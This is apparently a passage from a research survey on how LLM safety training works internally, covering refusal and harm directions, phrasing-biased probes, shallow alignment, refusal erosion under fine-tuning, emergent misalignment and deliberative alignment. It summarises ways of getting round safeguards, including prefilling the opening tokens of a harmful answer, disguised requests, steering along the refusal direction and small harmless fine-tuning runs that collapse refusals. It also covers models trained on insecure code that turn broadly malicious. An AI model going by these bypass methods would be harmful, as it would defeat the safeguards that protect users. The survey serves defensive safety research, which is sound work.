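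One of Arditi and colleagues' examples seems to conflict with this account. When they shifted a Gemma model's activations along the refusal direction, it refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous. That explanation suggests a changed judgement about harm, but the model may have generated it to fit an answer that had already begun as a refusal.

A single refusal direction may also describe newer models less well. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studied a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model's written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. Most of the evidence in this area comes from open models with no more than 72 billion parameters, many of which answer without reasoning first.

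### Recognising harm and answering anyway

The two directions help determine whether a model that answers a disguised harmful request has failed to notice the harm, which behaviour alone could not show. Zhao and colleagues measured both signals on such requests. The refusal signal was generally weak, but the harm signal was still strong for some kinds of disguise, though not all. So some disguises only prevent the refusal, while others seem to hide the harm from the model, which would have to learn to recognise it.

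The researchers used the harm signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by which centre its activations are closer to. On harmful requests that used persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which was trained specifically for this job. These results suggest that the harmfulness direction captures more than the typical wording of plain harmful requests, because a detector relying on that wording alone should have struggled. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the main model had wrongly refused.

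Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful instructions. The models stopped refusing, but the training barely changed their internal judgement of harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* likewise notes that a model that loses safe behaviour has not necessarily lost information about harm.

These results suggest that refusal is a rather fragile behavior, separate from the concept of harm. *HARC* (2026) also finds that harm and refusal have separable directions, and it proposes a way to link them.

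Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent. They suggest this could explain why training a model to accept one kind of harmful request often weakens its refusals of other kinds. If all categories share one refusal signal, training that weakens it for one category would weaken it for the rest. They had not tested this explanation.

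### Probes that learned the phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave reasons to distrust much of the earlier evidence from probes. They tested chat versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a probe to distinguish a public set of harmful prompts from a public set of harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets, which matched earlier studies.

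When tested on harmful prompts from datasets they were not trained on, the probes flagged between 0% and 31% of those in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. A probe can fail this way if its threshold is too high for the new data, even if it still scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. But the threshold alone does not explain at least one of the failures. A probe on the largest Gemma model flagged about 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another unfamiliar dataset, but only 16.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

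The training data may have contributed to this. One of the harmful sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while the harmless set, Alpaca, contains mostly instructions. A probe could separate the two by grammar and would then miss harmful instructions.

Wang and colleagues showed how easy the task was by building a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model. It was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Probes on the models' first layer, where the network has hardly begun to process the prompt, were 94% to 98% accurate.

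To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. In one example, an instruction for making a weapon became one for making bread. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions. The table shows how often the probes were right on prompts derived from AdvBench.

| Model | Familiar prompts | Harmless content in the original phrasing | Harmless content in new phrasing |
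|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless prompts as harmful when the phrasing stayed the same, but classified most of them correctly when the phrasing was new. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, so they had learned to react to particular words as well.

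The rewritten prompts were not perfect controls. GPT-4o was told to choose harmless words that sounded like the harmful ones, and one of the sample substitutions in its prompt was not a real phrase. Some of the rewritten prompts may therefore have been slightly nonsensical, and paraphrasing could have helped partly by making them sensible again. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since people wrote XSTest's questions and most of them make sense.

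### Why the two results can both be right

The studies differ partly in which tokens they examined. Wang and colleagues mainly read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the activations reflected refusal more than harm. A probe at that token could miss a harm signal that was present a few tokens earlier.

But position can't be the whole explanation. Chat models, including the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, refuse most AdvBench prompts, so a probe that had learned to detect a coming refusal should have done well on them. Wang and colleagues' probes on that model recognised 15% or 42% of the prompts, depending on the training set, so they must have relied on something other than refusal. The probes also failed in much the same way on pretrained models without safety training.

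The choice of layer doesn't explain the result either. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they moved their probes from the last layer to the middle one, where the probes detected between 32% and 46% of AdvBench.

A probe that relies on phrasing doesn't prove that the model does too. If the two sets used to train the probe differ in both harm and phrasing, either difference can separate them, just as the word rule and the harm rule fitted the invented set of 1,000 requests equally well. The probe will tend to use whichever difference is easier to read, so the activations could still contain a good representation of harm that the probe didn't use.

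Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. When they asked the same models directly whether prompts were safe, the answers were between 96.5% and 100% accurate, even on HarmBench and AdvBench. However, they asked about the original public prompts, many of which a word counter could classify. Asking about the rewritten prompts would have been a better test.

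### Probes trained on closely matched requests

A fairer probe needs training data in which phrasing doesn't reveal whether a request is harmful. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built such data from public collections of harmful requests. A Claude model rewrote each request in everyday language and wrote a harmless version that shared as many words with it as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about how people get cash out of an account they don't own, and the harmless one is about an account they jointly own. The typical pair differed in seven words, and the dataset contained more than a million requests.

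Single words could still have revealed which side of a pair was harmful, so the researchers tracked words that kept appearing on only one side and had later pairs use them on the other. This only partly worked, and after a final round of corrections, "never" still appeared on only the harmful side in 7,377 more pairs than on only the harmless side. That is about 1.4% of all pairs, so this word alone could not have helped a probe much, though many small cues might add up.

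Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as the chance that it rates a random harmless request as more harmful than a random harmful one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. They probed seven pretrained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, none of which had safety fine-tuning. With enough labels, the error was below 0.10 at every size. A separate check had suggested that about 5% of the pairs included a request with a questionable label, so no probe could be expected to reach zero error.

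This is much better evidence of a representation of harm than high accuracy on public benchmarks. But the test requests came from the same process as the training requests, so the result doesn't show that the probes would work on unfamiliar data. A probe trained on up to a million labels may also learn part of the distinction from the labels instead of finding it in the model.

A harder version of the task reduces both worries somewhat. The researchers placed the same pairs inside text meant to disguise a harmful request, and in about a fifth of cases the disguise also hid the deciding words. Every example ended with the same refusal, whether or not the request was harmful, so a probe could not succeed by detecting refusal. The error still fell below 0.15 for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and below 0.10 for those with at least 14 billion. Larger models also needed far fewer labels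 to reach an error of 0.15, about 1,400 for the 72-billion-parameter model compared with about 23,000 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Model size would probably matter much less if the probes were mostly learning the distinction themselves rather than reading it from the model.

Even these probes show only that information about harm is available inside the model. The evidence that this information affects the model's behavior still comes mainly from steering experiments like those of Zhao and colleagues. None of these studies steered with a direction calculated from closely matched pairs. Doing so would remove most of the doubt about phrasing.

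### When the concept forms

If the concept of harm comes from pretraining, safety fine-tuning mainly has to connect it to refusal. If fine-tuning creates the concept, the choice of examples determines what the concept covers.

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and found that it already existed in the pretrained version of the same model. The pretrained models' activations pointed along this direction on harmful prompts and much less on harmless ones. The researchers concluded that safety fine-tuning uses an existing representation instead of building a new one. But their harmful and harmless prompts came from public collections, including AdvBench and Alpaca, so the pretrained models may have partly represented a difference in wording between the two sets.

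Fine-tuning can change the refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) calculated refusal directions separately for pretrained and fine-tuned versions of several models. Steering the fine-tuned version with the pretrained version's direction had only a limited effect. So even if the fine-tuned model's direction can be recognised in the pretrained model, the pretrained model's own direction may not control refusal after fine-tuning.

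Wu and Wei provide the strongest evidence that the concept comes before safety fine-tuning, because their main experiments used only pretrained models, 20 from five families, and closely matched data. In every family, larger models had lower error on harmful requests. The models may still have learned about harm partly from safety policies and refusals by earlier chatbots, which pretraining text can include.

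Testing saved copies of one model, known as checkpoints, would be more informative because it would show how the concept develops during training. Wu and Wei did this with OLMo-3, an open model, but for truth instead of harm. They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones that differed only in the final name or term. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the probes' error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining, 0.111 in the finished pretrained model, and 0.096 after SFT, so about 92% of the improvement came before any fine-tuning. Preference training after SFT made almost no further difference when the probes had plenty of labels. Harm might develop differently, since safety fine-tuning deals directly with harm but rarely with facts such as where someone served in the army.

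*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report by Bryan Maruyama, Daniele Pace and colleagues, tracked seven categories of harm through 39 checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter model. It should carry less weight than the other studies, but it shows that a harmfulness direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without representing a concept of harm. On ordinary test data, the directions separated the two very well even at the start of pretraining, when the network's weights were still random. A random network can't have a concept of harm, so the directions must have been picking up particular words.

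In Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts, harmful and harmless requests share the same phrasing. When tested on these prompts, the directions performed near chance at first and improved during training, as one would expect if the model gradually learned something about harm. Directions from later in pretraining could also steer the finished chat model, though only modestly.

The directions changed most during SFT, and most of that change persisted through the later stages. After SFT, even a small push along these directions could greatly increase refusals. This fits the idea that fine-tuning gives a concept from pretraining more control over what the model does, but it also fits a change in the concept itself. And an increase in refusals is only indirect evidence that the model judges requests to be more harmful.

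Two models can also refuse equally often and still differ internally because of how they were trained. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares models that went straight from pretraining to safety training with models that saw harmful examples in between. Both had similarly low rates of harmful compliance on HarmBench, but at all three model sizes, those that had seen harmful examples were internally more susceptible early on.

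## Checking how deep the change goes and whether later training undoes it

If a model already represents harm before safety fine-tuning, the training may need to change the model very little to produce refusals. A small change could also be easy to reverse. Developers can check both by comparing the model before and after safety fine-tuning to see what changed, then comparing it again after further training to see how much of the change remains.

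### Where in the answer the change lies

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues, compares chat models with their pretrained versions one token at a time. The researchers took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and paired each with a harmful answer. They gave both versions of a model the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

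Dₖ = Σᵥ p_chat(v) log [p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two predictions are identical. Suppose only two tokens were possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the chat model gave the refusal token a probability of 0.98 and the pretrained model gave it 0.02, the divergence would be about 3.7. If the chat model gave it 0.6 and the pretrained model 0.5, the divergence would be only about 0.02.

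For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Safety fine-tuning made these models very unlikely to begin a harmful answer but hardly changed how they would continue one. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gives a harmful answer to these requests normally, but it continued harmfully 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first 40.

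Qi and colleagues considerably increased the divergence later in an answer by training differently, so the models could have differed more there. Any model often has few plausible next words in the middle of a sentence, but that does not fully explain the low divergence.

They also showed why changing the opening of an answer is enough to pass ordinary tests. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with one of five short refusal phrases, the rate dropped to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, it dropped from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. Neither model had any safety training, so both had learned from pretraining alone to continue a refusal once it had begun.

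Standard training does little to discourage the shortcut. People who write examples for SFT have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. RLHF scores answers the model has written itself, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning to penalise.

### Two remedies

The first remedy is to add the missing training examples, in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. The model had to refuse from the start half the time, and after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. They also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with answers the model had given before this training, to preserve its other behaviour.

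After this training, the model continued a harmful answer 2.8% of the time when given its first five tokens and 4.5% when given 40. The training also helped against two other ways of defeating safeguards, reducing harmful compliance from 84% to 1% in the best case and from 37% to 18% in the worst. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The paper doesn't report how the new model treats harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the improvement could have come from greater caution.

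The second remedy protects the opening tokens during later training. It multiplies the usual training push on each token by a weight, which works out as

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

where rₜ is the probability the model now gives the token in the training example, divided by the probability it gave that token before the new training. At the start rₜ is 1 and so is the weight. If training triples the probability of an early token, for which the researchers set β to 2, the weight falls to 0.2. For tokens after the fifth they set β to 0.1, and the same tripling leaves the weight at about 0.95. The model is therefore free to learn new content but can't easily change how it begins.

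Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful compliance from 1.5% to 88.9%, but with the protection the rate reached only 4.6%. Training on harmless summaries of conversations raised it to 23.4% without the protection and 3.2% with it, and the protected model's summaries were nearly as good. On school mathematics problems, the protection lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma's accuracy did not drop in this way, but harmless training had barely weakened its refusals even without the protection. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could use this method, but it doesn't protect a model once someone else has the weights and chooses how to train them.

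### What later work confirmed and revised

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) have since explained part of why the change is concentrated on early tokens, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A pretrained model tends to continue in whatever direction an answer has begun, so it can already predict the later tokens of a refusal fairly well. Because SFT pushes on a token of probability p with strength 1 − p, those later tokens have less effect on the model.

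Their proof covers both SFT and direct preference optimisation, but it assumes that p comes close to 1. In two Llama models, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum strength. That explains a bias toward early tokens, but perhaps not one as strong as Qi and colleagues found. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) extends the argument to RLHF and adds another cause of the bias, the influence of early tokens on all later predictions.

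A shallow change is a common result of these training methods, but it can be avoided. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard preference optimisation and a version that trains the model in stages suppress the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 with the standard method to 9.0 with the staged one, and the improvement appeared in all three models tested.

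Lyu and colleagues also question whether depth is the right goal. A model can refuse for many tokens and still produce harmful text later in the same answer. They argue that a model needs to be able to abandon a harmful continuation wherever one arises. That ability is closer to what we would expect from a system that understands harm, because harmful text is just as dangerous when it follows a refusal.

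### How little of the network changes

Token depth describes where in an answer the behaviour changes, but it doesn't show how much of the network has changed to produce that behaviour. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, by Samyak Jain, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, studies this mainly with small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combines an operation with some content, and the combination determines whether it counts as unsafe. In English, for example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both safe, but designing a bomb is unsafe. The researchers used SFT, preference optimisation or unlearning to train the models to give an empty response to unsafe inputs.

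The researchers then subtracted a layer's weights before safety fine-tuning from its weights afterward. The difference, ΔW, had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. It pushed activations mostly in directions that the original weights could not produce, so safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Preference optimisation and unlearning separated the clusters more widely than SFT did. When the researchers increased the size of ΔW in the SFT model, the model became harder to jailbreak and still handled safe inputs well, which suggests that ΔW caused the refusals.

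When the models answered disguised unsafe inputs, the activations were much like those for safe inputs, and ΔW barely affected them. These models failed to detect that the inputs were unsafe. But pretraining had apparently taught them nothing about which combinations were unsafe, so they had no earlier concept of harm for fine-tuning to use. Real language models do have one, if the probing studies are right. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but such clusters could form whether fine-tuning created a new distinction or amplified an old one.

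For the same reason, a very small change to the weights is weak evidence that the learning was superficial. Someone who already knows which mushrooms are poisonous only needs to be told not to serve them.

### Measuring what harmless training does to refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if none of the data is harmful. To measure this loss usefully, researchers need to test the model on both harmful and harmless prompts before and after training. They also need to do several training runs and check that the model learned its new task.

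In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) ran such a test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They trained it five times, each time on a fresh sample of 2,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. Before and after training, they gave it 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones, many of them from XSTest. A Claude model judged whether each response was a refusal, because searching for stock phrases misses refusals when fine-tuning has changed the model's style. The last column of the table is Youden's J, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones.

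| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% | 0.757 |
| Ordinary SFT | 81.0% | 7.3% | 68.4% | 0.737 |
| Equal weight on working and final answer | 85.7% | 10.2% | 67.4% | 0.755 |
| Still more weight on final answer | 89.2% | 11.3% | 64.8% | 0.779 |

After ordinary SFT, refusals fell by 14.5 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 12.5 on harmless ones, so J fell by only two points. Most of the drop in harmful-prompt refusals came from the model refusing less often in general. A tester who looked only at harmful prompts would wrongly conclude that the model had become much worse at recognising harm. Heimann and Jacob interpret the small fall in J as a sign that the model also became worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. They may be right, but two points is little more than the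 variation between runs.

The lower rows show results for a partial remedy that gives the working and the final answer equal weight in training. Ordinary SFT gives the final answer only about 5% of the weight, because it makes up about 5% of the tokens in a worked solution. Equal weighting recovered about a third of the lost refusals, with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers attribute this to how training divides its weight between the content it is meant to teach and the surrounding text. The work on token depth suggests a more specific reason. Every solution begins with the working, and equal weighting roughly halves the influence of those first words, so training may interfere less with how the model begins an answer.

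The size of the loss varies widely with the model and the data. Under the same procedure, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of the harmful prompts after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca's general instructions. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found similar variation across 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Alpaca weakened refusals in every model they trained on it. GSM8K weakened them only in OLMo-2-13B, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed typically changed the result by 5 points and once by 26, so a single run can be misleading.

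### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training made refusals collapse about as badly as training on random ones. They were testing an early suspicion that the collapse comes from a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset, because learning from them conflicts with the safety training. In the worst case, 100 harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests from near zero to 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

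To locate the damage, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's refusals were to small changes in its weights. After the harmless training, this sensitivity had increased 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with only 1.2-fold for the same measurement on science questions. They conclude that refusal depends on a narrow route from the model's representation of harm to its output, which small changes near the end of the network can disrupt. Training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) reduced the early damage but protected less as the amount of data grew.

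*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training can reach safety-relevant weights that it seems to avoid at first. Even if the first updates point away from these weights, the curvature of the loss gradually bends the path of training toward them. Under the paper's conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training multiplies it by 16. This is hard to reconcile with the timing that Cao and colleagues observed. After an eighth of the training, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points, whereas a fourth-power law would predict almost no rise by then. The law describes a loss rather than a compliance rate, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the theory doesn't yet seem to fit these cases.

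Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Safety Offset Learning* that the risk depends on whether the content is harmful and also on which of the model's existing behaviours the training changes.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and found that the models also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even odd tastes in art and music.

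One reading is that a model has a general internal notion of wrongdoing, so training it to do wrong in one area would turn it toward wrongdoing in all of them. If so, safety fine-tuning could connect the model's refusals to that notion, which is much broader than a list of alarming words.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this reading and then argues against it. Two teams had found internal features or directions that seemed to correspond to a malicious persona. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice developed very similar "misalignment directions", with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They also reported that broad misalignment was easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task.

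But the bad behaviour spread unevenly. Li and colleagues tested models on 822 prompts that a malicious model could answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how much the way the original model processed it differed from the way it processed the average training prompt. The greater the difference, the less malicious the trained model's response tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that gave the strongest correlation, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. Their automated judge also agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.60).

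Format also mattered. When the researchers rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Models trained on advice also had quite different misalignment directions from models trained on code. In one test, removing the direction taken from a code-trained model made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse.

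Their comparisons of these directions give another reason to doubt the strong reading. In Qwen, the direction for harmful medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction for harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The medical direction is therefore very unlikely to represent harm alone, and may represent something more like giving answers that most people would reject.

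The same comparisons, though, suggest that content had some effect. The medical direction had a similarity of 0.46 with the direction for the same medical content written as code, but −0.12 with the direction for tastes written as code, even though both pairs differ in format. The models may well represent features that different kinds of bad behaviour share, with format limiting how far training on one kind affects the others. Emergent misalignment is therefore only modest evidence for a general notion of wrongdoing, and it does not show that models rely on such a notion when they refuse.

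### A missing concept or a weak link

When training on harmless data makes a model answer more harmful requests, the model may have lost the ability to recognise them, or it may still recognise them but refuse less often. The harmful compliance rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a developer can restore refusals without teaching the model what harm is.

Cao and colleagues designed their study to separate these cases. They trained probes on each original chat model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and then applied the same probes, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. For each version they calculated

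retention = d′ after fine-tuning / d′ before

where d′ is the gap between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. A retention of 1 means that the original probe separates the two groups as well as it did before.

At the last token of the request, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, it was typically 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the rest. Less separation remained at this later token in models whose harmful compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87). The requests that a model went on to answer had also shifted furthest toward the harmless side at this token, but at the last token of the request they still looked about as harmful as the ones it refused.

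This fits the earlier finding that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its internal judgement of harm, and the mathematics experiment, where the model became less likely to refuse requests of any kind. But the near-perfect results depend partly on familiar data, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from new collections, typical retention at the end of the request was 0.84 in the weakened models. Even in the original models, the probes were much less reliable at telling new harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. The weakened models may have lost some of the concept, especially near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

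Guo and colleagues also tested for causes by copying activations between a safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version. The activations in the final layers determined whether the answer began with a refusal. This is partly true by construction, because the last layer's activations directly produce the next token, so their other observations are more informative. In the fine-tuned model, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. A few safety examples restored the refusals, much as SafeStyle's 50 examples preserved them for a particular style. Starting the answer like a refusal halved harmful compliance without changing the weights. A model that had forgotten what harm was would need more help than that, although a refusal-like opening also works on pretrained models and may bypass any judgement of harm.

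Something similar seems to happen within a single answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal state differs more and more clearly from its state during a harmless one. This difference is strong only at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, which the researchers inserted partway through the answer. It is much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens, where the model chooses what to write next. The model seems to have the information it needs to stop but not to use it while writing.

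These results make a weak link between the model's representation of harm and its refusals the better explanation when harmless training erodes refusals. They don't show whether that representation is broad or a crude one that covers only familiar kinds of request, because loosely attached refusals would be fragile in either case. Researchers could test this by taking a model whose refusals have weakened, restoring them with examples of a single kind of harm, and then testing it on very different kinds. If refusals came back for all of them, they would probably depend on something the different harms have in common.

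## Training models to reason about each request

If the link between recognising harm and refusing is weak, a developer can try to strengthen it by training the model to write out its judgement of a request before it answers. The judgement then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. Ordinary SFT can teach this. Each example contains a request x, some written reasoning z and an answer y, and the loss for one example has two parts:

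−log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z)

The first part of the loss trains the model to write the reasoning, and the second trains it to write the answer that follows. If the reasoning is 400 tokens long and the refusal is 20, about 95% of the tokens are reasoning, so a stock refusal sentence makes up far less of the training than it does in SFT on bare refusals. But the loss doesn't force the model to use its reasoning when it answers. If the model can predict the refusal from the request's wording, the second part will be small whatever the reasoning contains, so the model could still refuse based on wording and write an explanation first.

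### Deliberative alignment

The best-known method of this kind is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its o-series reasoning models (models that write a long chain of thought before they answer). OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many failures to the way earlier safety training required models to respond instantly and to infer the rules from labelled examples without seeing the rules themselves.

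Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has not been trained on safety data. The developers sort safety-related prompts into categories and add the text of the relevant policy to the system prompt. The model then reasons about each request and answers it. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.

The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to a policy that is no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn what the policy says to predict the reasoning. Researchers call this context distillation. Finally, the developers train the model with reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as part of the reward. The process doesn't require people to write any reasoning or answers.

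Leaving the policy in every prompt would be simpler. But it would slow each response, and the model might still miss the relevant passage, as Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*.

OpenAI did not release its training data, so other researchers had to work out the details themselves. For *STAR-1* (2025), they wrote policies for eight categories of harm, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o assigned each request to one or more categories, which gave about 41,000 requests with matching policies. The final training set has only 1,000 examples.

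In OpenAI's comparison, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering the harmless requests in XSTest that resemble harmful ones. Greater caution alone could not have improved both. In one published example, o1 decoded an encoded request, identified the user's aim of avoiding the police, recalled the policy and refused. In Broomfield and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o needed a separate rewriting step to combine those abilities.

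These were finished products that differed in much more than their safety training. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in the full paper on deliberative alignment, left out parts of the training in separate runs to see what each stage contributed. They concluded that SFT on reasoning gives the model a strong starting point, which reinforcement learning then refines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the disguised requests in OpenAI's tests came from methods designed to defeat models that do not reason this way.

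OpenAI later built GPT-5's safety training on the same two stages. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI still says reasoning allows its models to follow specific guidelines and policies, though the description is too general to show how closely the current method resembles the original. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) adapted the method in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using a similar prompt to produce reasoning about a constitution they had written.

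### Learning from one's own reasoning

Deliberative alignment depends on a model that can already reason well about a policy. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve that reasoning by repeatedly training a model on its own best attempts.

In each round, the model receives a request together with five safety rules and general rules about being helpful. Some examples also begin with flawed reasoning that the original model wrote without the rules, and the model has to notice the flaw and recover. If it fails to refuse a harmful request, the researchers add a hint that the request is harmful and let it try again. A safety classifier then selects the examples in which the model refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these examples, and the new model generates the examples for the next round.

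The loss is

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(z, y | x, ẑ)]

where ẑ is the flawed opening, z is the reasoning that follows it, y is the answer and E stands for the average over the examples. The rules and hints are absent from the formula because the model has to manage without them. The flawed opening appears only as context, so the model learns to recover from it but not to write it.

The filter checks only whether the model responded correctly, so a poor argument that ends in the right refusal stays in the training set.

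Wu and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, one from DeepSeek and one from the Qwen3 family, on 5,000 safety prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones. The table shows the share of responses that an automated judge classified as harmless after two rounds. The figures for disguised requests are averages over six benchmarks.

| Method | DeepSeek, plain requests | DeepSeek, disguised | Qwen3, plain requests | Qwen3, disguised |
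|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.4% | 21.9% | 93.6% | 20.8% |
| ZeroThink (no reasoning) | 99.2% | 58.9% | 98.0% | 25.0% |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 99.9% | 84.4% | 100% | 83.8% |
| SFT on reasoning about the rules | 99.9% | 81.1% | 100% | 87.4% |
| STAR-S | 99.9% | 93.6% | 100% | 95.8% |

The comparison doesn't include a model trained on bare refusals. The closest is ZeroThink, which removes the reasoning. It did almost as well as STAR-S on plain requests but far worse on disguised ones. The difference was greatest on two benchmarks that restate requests in forms very unlike ordinary language. On these, the DeepSeek model responded safely to 3.7% and 13.5% of requests with ZeroThink, hardly more than the original model, and to 88.0% and 89.9% with STAR-S.

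This is good evidence that reasoning helps the model keep refusing a harmful request when its form changes. The model may be restating the request in plain words as it reasons, and it refuses plain requests most reliably. But the safety prompts came from a collection that includes disguised requests, so disguises in general were not entirely new to the model.

Although the training used only single exchanges, it also raised Qwen3's safety score on a tool-use benchmark from 41.6% to 71.0%.

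### Whether the reasoning decides the answer

A model could decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason, then write reasoning that fits that decision. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* took the early view that the chain of thought was "load-bearing", because models could not think as well without it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether this holds for refusals.

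Researchers gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four open reasoning models. Each model wrote five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. The researchers scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If one chain always leads to refusal and another always leads to compliance, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each chain. If the model had decided before writing the chain, the choice of chain would not affect whether it complied.

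Holding the written reasoning fixed reduced the variation in all four models. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003. So the written reasoning affects whether a model refuses. But the experiment doesn't show that the quality of the argument matters, since reasoning that ends with a decision to refuse would probably produce a refusal however bad the argument was.

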